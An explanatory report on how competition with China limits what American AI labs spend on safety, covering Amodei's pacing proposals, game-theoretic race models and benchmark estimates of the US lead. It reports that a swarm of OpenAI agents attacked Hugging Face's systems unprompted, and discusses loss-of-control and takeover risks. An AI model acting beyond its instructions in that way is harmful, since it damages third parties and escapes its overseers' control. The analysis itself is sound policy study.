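# How competition with China affects what American AI labs can spend on safety

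## What does it mean to say that competition with China limits safety?

American AI companies and officials have argued for years that the United States cannot slow AI development, because Chinese companies would catch up. The argument matters for safety because much safety work takes time. When a company delays releasing a model to test it further, or waits to train the next one until it has better security, its rivals can use that time to work on their own models.

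The companies at issue are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. In the United States, the leaders are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, and Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models. Many of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some are small by American standards. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026 that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Chinese labs are also short of advanced chips, partly because American export controls limit the sale of these chips and of chipmaking equipment to China.

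### How a lab makes a frontier model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the lab runs an enormous quantity of text and code, much of it from the internet, through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, until it predicts well what comes next. Post-training follows, using narrower material: examples of good answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and practice tasks such as programming problems that software can mark right or wrong. The balance has shifted quickly toward post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

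The lab then tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving its users. It also builds filters to catch misuse. The lab's own staff may use the model for a long time before the public gets it. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

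Safety work can cause delays at any of these points, as it did several times at Anthropic in 2026. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* explains alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. And it kept Mythos, one of its strongest models, from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post that recounts the last two measures, points out that no outsider saw the original November date for pretraining. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay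 of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that the company postponed something.

In the Mythos case, the lab delayed the release of a finished model while development continued. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Postponing a pretraining run is much closer to pacing. The difference matters a great deal in a race because a lab that delays a release may lose sales and public standing without falling behind in what it can build.

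### What a lab spends on safety

Safety investment takes four forms: money, staff, computing power and calendar time. Frontier labs have plenty of money; Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Skilled people are scarcer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work alongside the training delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* differs slightly, reporting that dozens of technical staff had already moved and that the hundred, including some leaders of capabilities work, had yet to follow. In the short run, safety work competes directly with training for computing power, because a chip running an alignment experiment cannot train the next model at the same time.

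A lab that runs short of money, staff or chips can try to get more, but it cannot get back a lost month. People also measure the race in calendar time. The lead, as this report uses the term, is the time by which the best American models precede Chinese models of equal capability. A six-week delay therefore shortens the lead by six weeks if the rival keeps working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six weeks substantial because American labs are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

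The four overlap. If a hundred good researchers leave capabilities work, the next model will probably come later, even if nobody decides to delay it. But a lab that pays outside testers to work alongside its developers may lose no time. A large safety budget is therefore a poor measure of how far safety work has set a lab back against its competitors.

### The limit as Amodei stated it

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), which calls on the AI industry to slow down, contains the most exact version of the argument. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about that summer, labs had made drastically faster progress through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which in its full form needs no human involvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being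 asked to. He proposed that every frontier lab take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check its safety practices. Labs in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

He also wrote, in a passage that Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only as far as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, above all China, allows. If American labs give up more time than that, he wrote, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead", because they would not be pacing themselves.

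Suppose American and Chinese labs progress at the same speed, with the Americans *L* months ahead. If the American labs slow to a fraction *r* of that speed and the Chinese labs don't, the lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month and disappears after *L* / (1 − *r*) months. With an illustrative lead of eight months, China draws level after 16 months if American labs work at half speed, and after 32 months if they work at three-quarters speed. In both cases, American labs take eight months longer than they otherwise would have to make the same progress. The lead therefore limits the total extra time they can take before China draws level, however quickly they use it, unless something widens the lead again.

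This result depends on two assumptions, and both are open to dispute. One is that Chinese labs would keep their speed. The ChinaTalk article on a slowdown gives reason to doubt this, because Chinese labs gain so much from following closely, which it calls drafting, after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. They train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation), adopt proven methods and buy training data after the price has dropped. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to follow.

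The other assumption is that any lead above zero is enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. If officials insist on keeping a six-month lead, labs can use only the time beyond six months for safety, so a lab that is six months ahead has no time to use.

Amodei concluded that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, saw an unresolved tension here, since Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. On Amodei's premises the two are compatible, because a wider lead, which he hopes to get from tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would give American labs time to slow down. But this holds only if those measures work before the labs have used up that time.

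### Overtaking, power and lost business

People who bring up China in this debate fear different things. Some fear that Chinese labs would take the lead and keep it permanently. Thiessen (2026) makes this case in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column that quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril. The argument is that the United States could always answer a Soviet missile advantage during the Cold War by building more missiles, but AI is different because better AI builds better AI. Whoever is ahead improves faster, so a country that falls behind may find it "impossible for you to ever catch up", in Brose's words.

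Brose's argument is serious, but it can also support the other side. If a lead compounds, the United States, which has the lead now, should be pulling further ahead. The argument counts against a slowdown only if the slowdown is long enough for China to take the lead, so we still need to know how many months the United States can slow down before that happens.

Others worry less about who has the best model than about what Beijing could do with a very good one. Amodei, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they escaped those, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic also has a political argument, made in a May 2026 paper on American AI leadership, that democracies must lead because the countries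 in front can shape the rules and norms for AI. Amodei had earlier listed tools that he thinks autocracies could turn on their own citizens, including swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*).

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the military step "more asserted than demonstrated". A country that leads on benchmarks still has to find the minerals, make the components, build the factories and train the units before it can field drones. He asks which capability the lead is in, and whether it is large and durable enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures. These are fair questions, and they weaken the link between this fear and Amodei's limit. China could gain militarily while its best models still trailed, if it put them to use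 faster, and it could catch up on benchmarks without gaining much on the battlefield.

Another concern is money. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. That warning covers competitors in general, and a customer who leaves Anthropic may well go to OpenAI. ChinaTalk's article likewise concludes that revenue lost by American labs would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. At the national level, the concern is market share. David Sacks, as President Trump's adviser on AI, described winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". On this view, delaying a release is a loss even if the lab's research doesn't slow.

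Speakers switch between these fears and then treat evidence for one as evidence for all. Qian calls the result the "but China" bundle. In one of her examples, Chinese labs are held back by a shortage of advanced chips and memory, which more electricity would not fix, yet people cite the fact that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States as a sign that it will win. Wide use of AI in Chinese industry might affect economic or military strength, but it is weak evidence about whether Chinese labs would overtake American ones during a slowdown.

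### How the argument developed

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer, traces American anxiety about the race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used that anxiety in their appeals to the government. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in every area) and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

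People began using the argument against AI safety measures specifically after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. That June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win "global dominance" and the West would not. Amodei also thought little of the pause. He wrote in his September 2026 essay that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, so labs would not have known what to do with the extra time, a reason unrelated to China. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release, warned on a website funded by Andreessen's firm that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

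The Chinese competitor was largely hypothetical until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to shake American confidence. On the same day President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States had been able to make frontier or near-frontier models, and now there was one in China too. He treated R1 as a reason to tighten export controls but, like Sacks, not as a reason to slow down.

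The Trump administration made the race official policy in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The plan's opening line describes a race for "global dominance in AI", and the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and building data centres faster. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

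Amodei still spoke in those terms at Davos in January 2026. He said the United States could not slow down because it had "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", as quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Eight months later he was treating the rivalry as a limit on how far to slow down, which is a considerable change because it allows some slowing. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed his September essay. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

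The dispute then turned to how much the US could slow down and still stay ahead of China. In October, Parrack (2026) argued in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, that the US seems to have room to do so, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, not a research lead of a few months. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states must not "build AI first", and in the same essay he announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model.

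## Why would a rival make the leader spend less on safety?

Amodei's limit is the number of months American labs can lose before China draws level. It doesn't explain why a lab that is still ahead would skip precautions that protect the lab itself as well as everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers an explanation in a mathematical model that researchers still build on and that is simple enough to work through by hand.

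### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works. If the system doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 therefore has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

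Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it dislikes a rival's safe victory. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so an American with that view would see no difference between a world led by well-controlled Chinese AI and a catastrophe.

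With no rival, a team would choose complete safety, because cutting precautions would only lower its chance of success. A rival changes this because it can win by taking fewer precautions. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. The laggard then wins, and its expected payoff is just under *s* − Δ, its own chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if

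*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ / *e*.

So the leader can choose any safety level up to Δ / *e* without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. Because the highest possible level is 1, which means complete safety, the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ / *e*, which is the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. The laggard would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to catch up, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it accepts defeat, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the laggard gains nothing by cutting safety.

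In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalised the model and also worked out the laggard's choice of safety level. In this two-team case, the laggard's safety level is the leader's multiplied by 1 − *e*.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
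| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

A smaller lead or a more hated rival makes the leader take more risk, even though it knows exactly what the risk is. The direction of this effect matters more than the percentages, which aren't forecasts, since the units are arbitrary.

### The lead as time to spend

In every row of the table, the leader's safety level exceeds the laggard's by exactly the lead, so the lead limits how much more than its rival the leader can spend on safety. It limits the leader's total spending only when the rival spends nothing, which is the case Amodei described, in which Chinese projects don't pace themselves. If we read the model's units as months and Chinese labs spent three months on precautions, American labs with a six-month lead could spend nine months without falling behind. The argument therefore depends as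 much on how much safety work Chinese labs do as on how far behind they are.

Other writers have also treated a lead as time that can be used for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a healthy American lead would leave room to get safety right. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the leading American company keeps racing and one in which it slows down to make its systems safe. On this view, a country should develop AI quickly at first so that it can slow down when the systems are most dangerous.

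In the model, a longer lead allows more safety, but this doesn't mean that a real lab would use the extra time that way. The leader in the model spends its whole lead on precautions because it has no other use for the time. A real lab could also use it to win customers or get further ahead.

### What the racers know, and how many there are

Armstrong and his co-authors expected more teams and more enmity to make a race more dangerous, but were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities could do so too. Their model draws each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, and a wide range means that skill decides the race more than corner-cutting does. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Teams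 that know each other's capability cut corners when they are close, while teams that know only their own do so when they are weak, which adds less risk because a weak team rarely wins.

The risk can be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when the teams know everything. If enmity and the range of capabilities both fall to 0.5, the risk is 78% rather than 67%.

Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83% when capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 1. This matters because the American side consists of several labs, which may be racing each other as well as China. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

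Emery-Xu and colleagues objected that the team with the highest score always wins in this model, whereas research involves luck. They added a decisiveness parameter, which sets how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. In their formula, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 65% chance at a decisiveness of 6. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety barely improves a team's odds, so both sides stay safe. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

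This changes the finding about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in a very decisive race. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, that means a decisiveness above about 6. In less decisive races public knowledge helps, because a laggard that can see it is far behind stops trying to catch up by cutting corners on safety.

The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly, and by 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The case fits the paper's model well, but it was chosen as an illustration, so it isn't much of a test. It does show that overestimating a rival can be harmful,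 which is relevant to American claims about Chinese AI.

Their other main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. In the authors' terms, the race had become more decisive.

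They warned in 2023 that hype about language models could lead governments to overestimate how decisive the AI race was, and cited experts who placed human-level AI decades away. Those forecasts now look too slow. If Amodei is right that progress became drastically faster in 2026, labs can expect to gain more from each precaution they skip, and under the model they will therefore skip more.

The same paper assumes that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. It finds that a democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. This is close to what American officials fear about China. But the assumption is based on research into military casualties, which is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would regard an AI accident.

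### Is a close race the most dangerous kind?

In the 2013 model, a smaller lead never makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a closer race can be safer. The results differ because the 2022 model lets the racers wait. Each side learns more about the technology over time, and at each step it can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

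Suppose the laggard hates losing and has a technology that works fairly well but that it doesn't yet understand. If it waits, it will probably lose, so it deploys at once and takes the risk. If it had caught up, it could have had the same performance more safely, and it would have been more careful. A laggard that minds losing less, or is too far behind to have a chance, doesn't take that risk. In those cases the danger rises as it catches up.

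A wider American lead might make China give up if it fell hopelessly behind, or gamble if it were behind and frightened but still capable. Chinese labs make good models, so the second case seems closer for now. The gamble need not involve AI. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. These arguments suggest that the larger lead Amodei wants carries risks, although nobody knows how large a lead would make Beijing panic.

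Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone should help the laggard, because reducing enmity may work better. In their model, reducing enmity never raises the risk.

Their other result is that making a technology somewhat safer may lead racers who had been holding back to use it. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, if a deployment has more than about a 20% chance of causing disaster, both sides hold back their most powerful version while one side leads. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Research that cuts the danger from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. When enmity is high, racers are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so making it safer is more likely to help. A lab's safety investment may improve safety less than it seems to if the lab or its rivals respond by deploying more.

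### One winner and one finish line

In all these models, whoever finishes first wins a prize, but critics doubt that the AI race has a single prize or a single finish. Bauschard objects that nobody has explained what victory would mean. He points out that one country could have the AI model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while another has AI working in more of its factories, schools and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September, and a Chinese company a better one in October.

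Katzke and Futerman (2024) say in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing assumes a decisive military advantage for the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. That state's military capability would have to jump so quickly that other states couldn't match it or interfere. The new system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still threaten nuclear retaliation isn't at the winner's mercy. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, rivals can keep rough military parity.

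A better chatbot or coding tool would not come close to meeting those conditions. The usual reply, made by Chris Brose, is that a lead in AI compounds. That would produce the sudden leap, but it wouldn't by itself disarm a nuclear power. A more modest reply, which Bauschard accepts, is that a country can be harmed by a particular gap even if nobody wins the race. For example, China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure through computer networks and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. Bauschard's objection is an argument against the claim that the race has one prize, but it doesn't remove the more ordinary worry about falling behind in areas that matter.

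A smaller prize should make the race safer. In the 2013 model, this means lower enmity, because losing is less bad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise find that states have more reason to pause when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when they are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. But leaders act on what they believe about the prize, so a government convinced that the race has a single finish line will cut corners to reach it, even if there isn't one.

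Dropping the single finish line can also make a race less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each is slowed by all of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If the two sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, the safety level can fall to half of what it would otherwise be. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that this version is more realistic, since it happened without anyone having won a race.

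The assumption that safety always slows a lab down is also too simple. In a LessWrong discussion headed *ai arms race*, a commenter objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all in the real world. For example, a customer who asks an AI agent to tidy up a database doesn't want it to delete the records. Security can also protect a lab's lead. Katzke and Futerman note that a rival who steals a model's weights can close a gap at little cost, so a lab that spends six weeks on security may save more than six weeks of its lead by preventing a theft. The first precautions also probably cause the least delay, while the model treats the first and the last as causing the same delay.

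Some precautions make a product better or protect a lab's lead, so the lab has a commercial reason to take them whatever China does. Rivalry puts pressure on the others, such as weeks of testing for rare but terrible failures. Customers won't notice this testing if all goes well.

### If loss of control would harm both sides

Bauschard thinks advocates of racing contradict themselves when they expect AI to become powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national power but assume that the United States would still control it. Katzke and Futerman build their case on this contradiction. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, then argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

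They see three dangers. The first is war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. The second is losing control of the system. An AI that could defeat any army would be especially dangerous to lose control of, and the rapid progress needed to produce it would leave little time to develop controls. The third is that even if the United States won and kept control, the few people who ran the system would have enormous power over everyone else in the country.

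Given these dangers, they call the situation a trust dilemma. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, racing is the best reply to a rival who races, but restraint is the best reply to a rival who holds back. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both sides hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper, read in the usual way, has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would contradict the text.)

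With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The paper concludes that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 for mutual restraint, a number chosen to show how much better that outcome would be. If the value were 3, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

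They also show why a rational state might race without such trust. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. If Washington considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build, since 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

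A disaster that harms both sides doesn't by itself turn a race into a trust dilemma. In the 2013 model it harms both sides equally, and the leader still takes the risk. With the same lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, both sides would gain from a deal to choose complete safety. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.6, and the laggard would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. But the laggard could then break the deal, cut its safety to just under 0.7, win the race, and get nearly 0.7. So a side that races alone can do well in this model, whereas Katzke and Futerman think it does badly, because racing risks war and tyranny as well as disaster. In the 2013 model, the laggard would have no reason to break the deal if the leader's lead were at least as large as the enmity between the two sides, and the leader could then take every precaution.

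Roussel and colleagues put both possibilities in one model. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure that the authors base on surveys of experts. Depending on the size of the gap between them and the cost of losing control, one of four things happens:

- Both pause, because catastrophe would be so costly that neither wants to race.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
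- Each would pause if it could trust the other to do so.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Amodei fears the last of these, and trust wouldn't prevent it, because the laggard wants to race even if it knows that the leader has stopped. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, argues that the first is becoming more likely as experts and the public worry more about AI. Two of its authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its evidence comes largely from open letters and Western polls, which are a poor guide to what leaders in Beijing or Washington believe.

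Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the shared danger doesn't restrain anyone once a race has begun. Suppose Beijing is certain to launch a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe unless Washington first launches one that is just as risky. The chance of catastrophe is then 20% whatever Washington does, so its decision depends only on the prize, however large the catastrophe would be. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan reads that model as describing the choice before a race starts, when each side can still influence the other.

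The argument is valid, but it assumes that the rival is certain to launch and that the two systems are equally dangerous. If Washington's caution made Beijing less likely to launch, or if the delay made either system safer, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan also assumes that the country in second place gets almost nothing, which Bauschard disputes. Tan's own remedies include sharing the prize, so that coming second is less bad. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a bargain of this kind, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

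Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to end the race, will not affect its speed. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei called for a slowdown and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, which is weak evidence against the prediction. But the delay is much shorter than the lead Amodei thinks American labs have, so Anthropic has not yet had to choose between caution and staying ahead of China.

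## How far ahead of China are American labs, and how much lead is enough?

The lead is a known number in the race models, but in reality researchers have to estimate it, and their estimates for 2026 range from about four months to about nine. A lab that spent six weeks on security would stay ahead at either end of that range. A slowdown that set American labs back six months would let China catch up if the lead were four months, but not if it were nine.

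### Turning test scores into months

Researchers convert test scores into a lead in months by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculates how long ago an American model first scored more than one point above the best Chinese model available that day. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the gap reached 14 months, the widest Epoch found. The narrowest gap was four months, and the average up to December 2025 was seven.

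The gap grows by a day every day that Chinese labs release nothing better, then drops suddenly when they do. By December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the gap had reached eight months. The lead therefore looks smaller just after a big Chinese launch than just before it, even if neither country's pace has changed.

Epoch AI separately estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private, by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. People often quote this as the Chinese gap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but it comes from a more generous test. Epoch re-estimates every score many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it does better in at least 5% of those trials. The gap is six months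 if the open model must have the higher score outright.

The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. The four-month figure is therefore poor evidence that China had nearly halved the gap since 2025. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so if anything open models had fallen slightly further behind.

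### What government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. It then tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it. On cyber tasks, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

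A July study by Britain's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, similarly found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models did gain ground, at least on these tasks.

A few months can still be a long way in ability. When the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July, it did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, as The Decoder reported. How wide the margin looks also depends heavily on the test. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two Anthropic models, in per cent, show how much:

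| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Turning browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

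All three models score close to the maximum on the first two tests, so a better model could not score much higher. Someone who looked only at the maths scores would conclude that China had caught up.

Two reports from the autumn seem to contradict each other. On 5 October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the best Chinese model was just 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said that the gap could widen to nine months, because Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips and American labs had made distillation harder. It cited an Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind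 Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

The LiveBench result is weaker evidence because it comes from one benchmark, and a 3% difference in score could represent a few weeks' progress or a year's. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. But the nine-month figure is a forecast, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that set Chinese models back slightly. Six to seven months is the best current estimate for publicly released models, and ChinaTalk's December article on a slowdown also uses that estimate.

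### What the measurements miss

Epoch dates each model by its public release, so it doesn't count the months when American labs keep their best models in-house. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, based on its author's personal estimate, which brings the lead to eight or nine months. For Mythos alone, the correction would be about four months.

Whether to make this correction depends on the question. A lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so the internal date matters in a race to improve AI. The public date matters more to a hospital worried about criminals downloading a Chinese model.

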